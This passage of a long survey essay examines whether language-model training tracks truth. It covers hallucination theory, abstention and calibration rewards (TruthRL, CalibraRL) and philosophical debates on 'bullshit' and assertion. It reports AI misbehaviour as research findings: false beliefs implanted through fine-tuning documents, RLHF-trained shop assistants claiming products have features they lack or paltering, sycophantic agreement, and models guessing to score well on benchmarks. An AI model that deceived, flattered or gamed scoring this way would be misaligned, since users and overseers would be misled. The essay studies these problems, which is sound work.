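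Even a document that denies a claim may help to implant it. A warning at the top that everything below is false takes up only a few tokens, and training still rewards the model for predicting the false sentences that follow. gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, fine-tuned a model on documents with various warnings and reported that plainly stating that the document was false did little to stop the model from learning the claims. Attributing the text to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert reject it, helped significantly. gabeorosan suggests that these framings work better because they resemble ones the model saw in earlier training. The experiment was informal, so it is only weak evidence. Its results are compatible with the finding about authority, because Slocum and colleagues varied who made the claim but always presented it as true.

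### If the same training installs truths and falsehoods

These results support what one might call the symmetry argument. An answer tracks the truth if it would have been different had the facts been different. But developers can use the same loss, optimiser and kind of documents to teach a model that Australia's capital is Canberra or that it is Melbourne, and Slocum and colleagues implanted both true and false claims. The facts about Australia affect training only if they have affected the training text. By this argument, the process therefore doesn't track the truth, even when it teaches a true answer.

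A defender of language models can reply that teaching a model a falsehood isn't quite like teaching it a fact, because false claims tend to conflict with more of what the model has already learned. The claim that Melbourne is Australia's capital would conflict with what writers mention in passing about Canberra, much as the inverse cube law conflicts with the rest of physics. Blatant falsehoods are difficult to implant, which supports this reply.

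Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested it without any prior knowledge in the way. He trained small networks from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that his generator could have produced:

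$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A network that simply matched its training data would score 50%.

The combined probability of the wrong answers matters because a model can favor the right answer without any preference for truth. Suppose 40% of writers called Canberra the capital, and 20% each named Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A model that copied these proportions would still give "Canberra" as its most probable answer, although most writers were wrong. Comparing the right answer with only one wrong answer can make this copying look like a preference for truth.

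When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solutions got 48.8%, and the small shortfall from 50% came mostly from differences in length. The contrast held in networks of up to 3 billion parameters. Krestnikov also trained networks on a mix of original Wikipedia paragraphs and copies in which he had changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". These networks showed no preference for the true versions. When errors were consistent, networks favored the more common version. When 60% of the mathematics texts followed the false rule, the networks preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

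These networks were small and mostly learned mathematics. Their preference for truth over random errors was modest, and the smallest networks showed none in the main experiment. The networks did prefer the truth to one consistent false rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He also withdrew his earlier claim that the longer a false rule takes to describe, the more strongly networks filter it out. His results suggest that training can filter out scattered mistakes but usually not a consistent falsehood.

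So the reply succeeds only in part. Checking a claim for consistency with earlier training filters out some falsehoods, but it compares the claim with other texts, and a surprising truth can fail that test as easily as a lie. For example, Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that certain newsworthy real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, hadn't happened. The false version was often more plausible to the model even before this training, because the real events were so unexpected. Philosophers have made a similar objection to coherence theories of truth, since a well-constructed fairy tale can be perfectly consistent.

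The symmetry argument also proves less than it seems to because it covers only the training step. As with raters who look up the answers, it matters why developers chose the documents. If they chose documents that say "Canberra" because someone had checked, the whole process tracks the truth about the capital, even though the training step would have worked with either city.

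## Can a model be rewarded for being right?

When developers train a model on documents, any checking happens beforehand, when someone chooses the documents. Developers can instead check the model's own answers during training and reward the right ones. How reliable this makes the model depends a lot on how they score its responses to questions it can't answer. If they penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", the model learns to guess, and pretraining leaves many questions it can only guess at.

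### Why pretraining leads to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors by comparing the task of producing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

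For the judging task, half the statements come from the training texts, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

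Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces an error, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements it would accept and how often such statements occur in the texts.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake. If the model accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the texts, a calibrated model must also produce rejected statements a tenth of the time. Rejected statements that are valid can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, which is small when errors far outnumber truths, and the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 comes from each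 kind of mistake being possible on only half of the test.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small for the same reason that it drove the probability of "Canberra" towards 0.7 when it was the answer in 70% of the texts. If the model produced acceptable statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss.

Birthdays show what the bound means in practice. Suppose the training texts mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next mention would concern somebody new is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The model can't infer a new person's birthday from patterns in the texts, but a calibrated base model still names dates as often as writers do, and 364 in 365 of its guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect base models to hallucinate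 on at least 20% of birthday facts. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may have memorised them. Capital cities appear so often in the texts that, by the same reasoning, the model should make few errors about them.

The theory is less useful for explaining errors that writers share. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a fact is any statement that the source of the documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version does separate valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the texts contain only valid ones, so the proof does not apply if most writers call Sydney the capital of Australia. Kalai and colleagues discuss copied mistakes under "garbage in, garbage out"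 but do not analyze them formally.

The bound applies only to calibrated models that keep making statements at the rate writers do, so it also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, emphasises that a model can abstain. A program that answers only from a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Post-training could in principle make a chatbot abstain more often.

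### How grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. On average, answering earns

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. The table gives this average for three values of $L$.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading ($L=0$) | An error costs 1 | An error costs 3 |
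|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores better on average by abstaining if a wrong answer loses three points, but not if it loses one. With a 20% chance, abstaining is better under either penalty. Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer also earns zero, so abstaining is never better, however small the chance of being right.

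Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of the result. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

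Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is the score a program would get by always writing "I don't know".

They then added a safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With ordinary questions, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring rule was included in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Guessing certainly scores better on average than abstaining when only accuracy counts, but it is harder to show that leaderboards are the main reason models still guess. Developers also train on private data and rewards,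 and models also learn to guess from worked examples that never include "I don't know".

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, that takes off points for wrong answers and none for declining. Its hallucination rate is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. A model that gets 90 questions in 100 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 1 has a rate of 90%, while a model that gets 10 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 33%.

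The website Live in the Future listed rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors. It divided GPT-5.5's 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concluded that the model gives 1.51 false answers for each correct one. But the two percentages add up to 143%, so they can't be shares of the same questions. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right. The model therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or about 0.65 wrong answers for each right one, which is still a lot of guessing given that it could have declined to answer.

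### Training with a penalty for errors

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, built the penalty into training. They gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a reward that scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer. They trained two chat models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested them on it and three others.

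The training method was GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of a group of answers to the same question. Suppose a group of ten has two right answers, five wrong ones and three abstentions. If right answers score 1 and everything else 0, the average is 0.2. The wrong answers and the abstentions are all 0.2 below it, so training makes both less likely. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.3. The abstentions are now 0.3 above it and the wrong answers 0.7 below, so training moves the model from guessing to abstaining. The same reward discourages abstention on questions the model usually gets right. If seven of the ten answers had been right, two wrong and one an abstention, the average would be 0.5, which is above the abstention's score of 0.

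The table below shows Llama's average results over the four test sets. The final column is the share of attempted answers that were right.

| Set-up | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without retrieved documents* | | | | |
| Instructions only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
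| *With retrieved documents* | | | | |
| Instructions only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

Without documents, the three-way reward gave the model no new correct answers, and the number it got right fell slightly. Errors dropped sharply because the model abstained more often. Qwen's right answers fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. The right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's accuracy by 4.6 points, but the share of attempted answers that were right didn't improve. Most of the gain may have come from guessing at questions the model used to decline.

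With documents, both rewards also made the model better at answering, presumably because it learned to use the evidence they contained. This is a gain in context grounding, a different skill from recalling facts.

Abstention is useful only if the model can pick out the questions it would get wrong. The model with the right-or-wrong reward answered every question and got 36.7% right. If it had declined 48.5% of the questions at random, it would have answered about 19% of the full set correctly. The model with the three-way reward declined that many and still answered 31% of the full set correctly. So these models have some usable information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong, and a suitable reward can train them to use it. They could also do this on three sets of questions they hadn't trained on.

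Developers can also choose how cautious the model should be. With a reward of $a$ for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when $2p - 1 > a$, so the model should answer if its chance of being right is above 25% when $a$ is −0.5, 50% when it is 0, and 75% when it is 0.5. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with all three values. On CRAG with documents, it abstained more as the reward rose, as the arithmetic predicts, declining 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions, and its errors fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%. Accuracy was also about six points lower with the highest reward than with the middle one, so some of the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been right.

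### Rewarding honest confidence

A user may prefer an answer marked "60% sure" to either a flat assertion or a refusal. The Brier penalty, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950, rewards accurate confidence. If a model states confidence $q$, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ when the answer is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong. For an answer whose true chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty is

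$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%.

By itself this penalty has a loophole, because a model that gave an absurd answer and claimed 0% confidence would lose nothing. Mehul Damani and colleagues closed it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by having the model write an answer and a confidence, and subtracting the Brier penalty from a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is

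$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real chance. They found that this improved calibration without lowering accuracy, while training on right-or-wrong rewards alone had made calibration worse. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and whose later version, after reinforcement learning, was much less so.

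Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026), in *CalibraRL*, added a Brier penalty to TruthRL's scheme. Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for answering is

$$2y - 1 - 0.5\,(c-y)^2$$

where $c$ is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A wrong answer with $c = 0.9$ scores −1.41, and one with $c = 0.3$ scores −1.05.

The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. Suppose a group of attempts contains one right answer, four wrong ones and some abstentions. If we assume beforehand that every level of accuracy is equally likely, these results give an 89% probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below one half, and each abstention earns 0.39. With four right and one wrong, each abstention loses 0.39. This corrects an oversight in the simpler scheme, which gives an abstention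 0 whether the model was about to guess or about to give the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues gave every version of their models the same five Wikipedia passages for each question. Their published scores imply the following results for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The last two columns subtract 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
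|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% | −9 | −82 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% | −1 | −102 |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 14 | −24 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 14 | −10 |

CalibraRL's rate of right answers was 7.2 points lower than TruthRL's, and its rate of wrong answers was 7.3 points lower. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the two methods score about the same. CalibraRL scores higher if a wrong answer loses 3, but a model that never answered would then score higher than both. CalibraRL's results were better with Qwen. On trivia questions, its version of Qwen gave more right answers than TruthRL's (63.2% against 59.7%) and fewer wrong ones (15.4% against 19.3%).

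Zhang and colleagues also report that calibration error fell by 30.8% on average. To measure it, they group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Llama on Natural Questions, the error fell from 0.318 to 0.193. But they measured it only on questions the model answered, and after training the model declined many it used to get wrong. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43% to 69%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply that its average confidence rose from about 0.75 to 0.88. Its calibration would then have improved because it declined more of the questions it would have got wrong, not because it became less confident in the answers it gave.

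### Knowing and telling

Models also give wrong answers to questions they can sometimes answer correctly. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this "know–tell gap" in *FAITH*. They asked each question six times with different worked examples, and counted the model as knowing the answer if at least one attempt was right. This measure is generous, because a model with a one-in-five chance of being right on each attempt would count as knowing the answer 74% of the time, if the attempts were independent. By this measure, a Llama3-8B model after ordinary fine-tuning correctly answered only 61.5% of the questions it "knew".

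In their method, a second network predicts whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is "honest", which here means only that its six answers agreed. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times counts as honest. The model receives these predictions in words. Fine-tuning with these descriptions raised the share of known questions that the model answered correctly to 72.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 73.8%, and another network that revised the answers using Wikipedia raised it to 74.3%.

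Reinforcement learning contributed only a little here, and the reward formula may explain why. The reward is a number between −2 and +2 that depends on the model's state of knowledge about the question, plus 1 if the answer is right. The first number is the same for every answer to a given question, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one answer to another. Still, the overall result supports the earlier evidence of hidden knowledge, since fine-tuning recovered many answers that the model had failed to give reliably.

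Choosing only between answering and abstaining is too coarse for long answers, because a biography can contain twenty true claims and three false ones. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to leave out or soften claims that depended on unreliable steps. The training labels came from checking claims against search results. The training raised Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 69.1 on a score that combines the share and number of supported claims. Further training with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6. An abstention method lowered the same model's score to 30.2 because it discarded true claims along with false ones.

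### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Abstention training makes a model's answers more reliable by removing bad ones. Researchers disagree about whether rewards can also make a model capable of answers it couldn't give before. Most of the evidence on this comes from mathematics and programming.

In a 2025 paper, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that training with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions that its base model could already produce. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With a chance $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

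$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but given 100 attempts it has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once. Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than base models when each had one attempt. With more attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them, which suggests that training made some solutions more likely but caused the models to lose others.

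The mathematics of the training gives some support to this view. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and this penalty, the final probability of an answer $a$ to a question is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is its probability before training, $r(a)$ its reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^5$, or about 148. A 5% chance becomes 89%. A one-in-a-million chance becomes about one in 7,000, and an answer with no chance stays there.

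GRPO is also limited in practice because it learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, about two-thirds of groups of eight would have no right answer. For the same reason, rewarding a model's own answers would almost never bring out hidden knowledge, which a probe can detect but the model doesn't put into its answers.

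But the formula treats each question separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on easy problems can change how it answers hard ones. Suppose a problem takes six steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem about 0.07% of the time. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the six-step problem 53% of the time, even though it was never rewarded for solving a six-step problem.

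In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model invented functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't trained on, including longer ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data did not produce this ability. Because the functions were invented, the base model is unlikely to have seen the combinations before.

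These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. In one sense, the base model could already solve six-step problems, since it would have succeeded eventually with 10,000 attempts. But for anyone who has to rely on a single answer, raising the success rate from 7 in 10,000 to 53% is a new ability. Reinforcement learning probably adds little when a model can't do one of the steps, but it can add a lot when the model can do all of them and rarely combines them.

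### From mathematics to facts

Reasoning can supply a mathematical answer that the model has never seen, and it can do the same for some factual questions. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The information was available, but the model needed a procedure to get at it.

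Kalai's birthday is different, because a model can't work it out by reasoning. Rewarding correct answers could still teach the date, but only if the model happened to guess it. With 365 dates to choose from, a group of eight guesses contains the right one about 2% of the time. When that happens, the model learns that one birthday from the answer key and nothing about anyone else's. Developers who have the key could teach the date far more efficiently by putting it in a training document.

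Many questions fall between these cases because they combine several facts, such as which of two composers was born first. The evidence on composing steps should carry over to these questions, and the TruthRL results are weak evidence that it does. Two of the test sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, consist of questions that link facts together. When the models answered without documents, the right-or-wrong reward raised the share of Qwen's attempted answers that were right from 29% to 34% on HotpotQA and from 9% to 13% on MuSiQue. Llama also improved on both, but by less. Neither model gained a full percentage point on the other two sets. The training questions were factual, so these results don't show that practice in mathematics would have the same effect.

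Reasoning can also lead a model further from the truth, since later steps build on earlier errors. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models often hallucinate more than comparable models that don't reason. Caution may transfer to other subjects better than knowledge does. After TruthRL training on factual questions alone, Llama made fewer errors on a set of school mathematics problems (12.7%, down from 16.3%), and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

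Shanahan objects that post-training only skews a distribution over words. This is literally true, and the formula above describes the skew exactly. But when a pupil learns geography, the probabilities of her answers change too. It matters what the change depends on, and with a verifiable reward it depends on the answer key. The model also learned more than the answers in the key, since it declined the right sort of questions on sets it had never trained on.

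The objection still has some force because the model's caution seems to depend on its own uncertainty, which is only loosely connected to the facts. Zhang and colleagues found that before training, many of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. Having the model answer twice doesn't catch these errors either, because a model that has firmly stored "Sydney" will write "Sydney" both times. None of these rewards would push such a model to be less confident unless the question is in the answer key.

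## Does it matter that a model may have no intention to tell the truth?

A reward can make a model's answers more accurate without giving the model any wish to be accurate. Some philosophers think this is a serious defect, and that nobody should trust a system that doesn't care about truth even when it happens to be right. Their objection runs together three properties that usually coincide when people speak sincerely. A statement can be true, it can be honest (it matches what the speaker believes), and the speaker can make it with the aim of saying something true. Each can occur without the other two:

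| Speaker | Says the capital of Australia is | True? | Honest? | Aimed at truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prankster who thinks it is Sydney and wants to mislead a tourist | Canberra | Yes | No | No |
| A guest who thinks it is Sydney, but would agree with whatever his host said | Sydney | No | Yes | No |
| A teacher who knows it is Canberra and makes a slip of the tongue | Melbourne | No | No | Yes |

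The tourist who meets the prankster gets the right answer. People care whether a speaker is honest and trying to get things right partly because they usually can't check what the speaker says, and such a speaker is more likely to be right. It may be possible to make a model reliable in some other way.

### The indifference argument

The case against models draws on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986. Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, from the bullshitter, who says whatever suits him and pays no attention to whether it is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether they do. The remark may well be true. The bullshitter hides what Frankfurt, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, calls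 "his enterprise". He seems to be informing people when he is doing something else.

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT. They argued that a language model without intentions doesn't intend to say what is true, so it is indifferent to truth. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is what its developers built it to do, which is to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. Such a model will be right more often than chance because true sentences are often likely ones, but a good human bullshitter will also be right more often than chance. Hicks and his co-authors call bullshit "soft" when the speaker doesn't intend to mislead anyone about its agenda and "hard" when the speaker does. They are sure that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

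A model's lack of intention to tell the truth doesn't determine how reliable it is. A thermometer has no intentions either, and its readings are reliable because its makers chose a liquid that expands with heat. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot sounds like a sincere person, so users may trust it as they would trust one, but their trust isn't evidence of its reliability.

The second half is more persuasive, at least about a base model. To explain how a program could have goals, Hicks and his co-authors compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection, which can give a trait a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière use a similar idea to explain how a model's states could refer to things. But if selecting for human-sounding text gives a model the function of sounding human, then selecting for answers that match a checked answer key should give it the function of being right about questions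 of that kind. Chatbot developers have usually rewarded a mixture of things, so one model may have both functions.

Other philosophers think models may well have beliefs and goals. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models meet several theories' conditions for having internal representations. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Cappelen and Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from what models visibly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and conclude that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Even if they are right, a model need not want to tell the truth, and one that wanted above all to please people would still be unreliable.

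In her reply, Fisher judges a system by how it produces claims rather than by its state of mind. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as responding to a factual question with a claim that the system hasn't first assessed for truth or falsity. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, although she knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 and a soaked Major smiling good-naturedly. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of any such incident. Fisher notes that other users could still get invented accounts, so the improvement probably didn't last, but she thinks it shows that improvement is possible. By her definition, a model that checks its drafts against outside sources is no longer bullshitting, even if the sources are poor and the answer is false.

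That seems right about bullshit, since we'd call someone who repeats a bad newspaper's claims mistaken rather than a bullshitter. It also means that a system can pass Fisher's test and still be wrong most of the time. It is also unclear what counts as assessing a claim. Fisher assumes that an unaided model only computes how probable each word is. The experiments on truth directions suggest that networks also register whether a statement agrees with what they have stored, and rewarding a model for abstaining during training makes its answers depend on some such signal.

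### Is a model's answer an assertion?

Another of Fisher's objections to Hicks and his co-authors is that only a speaker can bullshit, and on the standard view, saying something requires the right kind of intention. The wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* likewise argues that Frankfurt's concept presupposes an agent capable of knowledge, so applying it to a language model is a category error. On this view, a chatbot's false answer is neither honest nor dishonest, because the chatbot hasn't asserted anything.

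Whether a model's output counts as assertion matters because people who assert things take responsibility for them. Listeners can ask a speaker for reasons, and can blame or stop trusting the speaker if the claim turns out to be false. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, thinks we can hold a model's output to these standards without crediting the model with beliefs. If a model with no access to a calendar writes "The meeting is at 3 PM", it has given someone a claim to rely on without anything to back it up. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn set a stricter test, which requires that the system's outputs have the function of describing things and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. They think that fine-tuning for correctness may meet the first condition, but that current models fail the second. A penalty during training is a sort of sanction, but the developers impose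 it, usually long before the model misleads anyone in conversation.

If the model can't take responsibility for its claims, someone else has to. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. It didn't need a theory of what counts as an assertion, because a company is responsible for the information on its website whether a person or a program produced it.

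### Measuring indifference

Researchers can test for indifference without deciding whether a model has a mind, by checking whether its claims vary with the information it has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a "Bullshit Index" for this purpose. They estimate how strongly a model believes a statement, $p$, by putting it to the model as a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of the answer "true". They then check whether the model claims in its reply to a user that the statement is true ($y = 1$) or false ($y = 0$). The index is

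$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two across many statements.

Suppose a model acting as a shop assistant gives a 90% probability that each of five televisions has a certain feature, and 10% for each of five others. If it tells customers that the first five have the feature and the others don't, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the second five, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that told customers the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because a systematic liar isn't indifferent to the truth. The index therefore can't distinguish honesty from systematic lying without the sign of the correlation. It is also undefined for a model that claims the feature for all ten, even though that model's claims don't depend on its beliefs at all.

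The main experiment used a simulated shop where a user wants a product with a particular feature. Liang and colleagues varied the information in the assistant's instructions about the cheapest of three products, and compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
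|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The training rewarded high satisfaction ratings, and more than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top one. Judging by its multiple-choice answers, the model could still identify which products had the feature, so the training had mostly changed what it told customers.

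"Indifference" is a slight exaggeration even here. The trained model denied that the product had the feature 25.8% of the time when it was absent, against 1.2% when it was present, so the facts had some influence despite a strong bias toward saying yes. The measure of belief is also one of the model's answers, and treating a multiple-choice answer as closer to what the model believes than a reply to a customer is an assumption. The experiment covered two small models, Llama-3-8B and the older Llama-2-7B, on a single task, with a reward that ignored whether the customer was happy with the product later. It shows what a reward for satisfaction can do, but most developers' rewards include more than that.

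Some of the misleading replies contained no false statements. Liang and colleagues give the example of an investment adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. This is called paltering, and such a statement can be true, and honest in the narrow sense, even when it is made with no aim of informing anyone. In the shop, paltering reduced the value customers got from their choices by an estimated 0.49 points before RLHF and 0.89 points after, when it did more harm than unsupported claims. These estimates call for some caution because a language model labelled the replies, and people agreed very little about which ones were paltering.

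### Sycophancy

The pleasing answer in the shop was that the product had the feature, and in conversation it is often whatever the user already thinks. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one, and that reward models trained on people's choices sometimes scored such answers higher too.

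DeVilling concludes that RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". This goes too far, since developers often tell raters to reward accuracy and some raters look things up. But even a small preference for agreement can have a large effect. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user. If training reaches the best balance between reward and staying close to the starting model, with the same penalty weight of 0.2 as in the earlier example, it multiplies the odds of agreeing by

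$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.2} = 1.5^5 \approx 7.6$$

A model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 88% of the time.

Something similar seems to have happened with ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, within days of release because it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

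An ordinary test of factual knowledge can fail to detect a model that always agrees with its users. Suppose everyone who asks for Australia's capital mentions their own view, and 70% correctly think it is Canberra while 30% think it is Sydney. A model that always agrees will be right 70% of the time and will never correct anybody. The same model may get full marks on a test because it answers "Canberra" whenever the question doesn't hint at an answer. Rewards based on an answer key can remove the incentive to agree, but only if the training questions include users with mistaken opinions, so that agreeing with them counts as an error.

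### What honesty training can correct

If a model has the right answer but says something else, developers can try to train it to say what it believes. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared ways of doing this at Anthropic in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They count any statement a model believes to be false as a lie, whether or not the model intends to deceive. If someone asks a model for a wrong answer about the capital of France and it says "Toronto", it has lied in this sense, although it has misled nobody.

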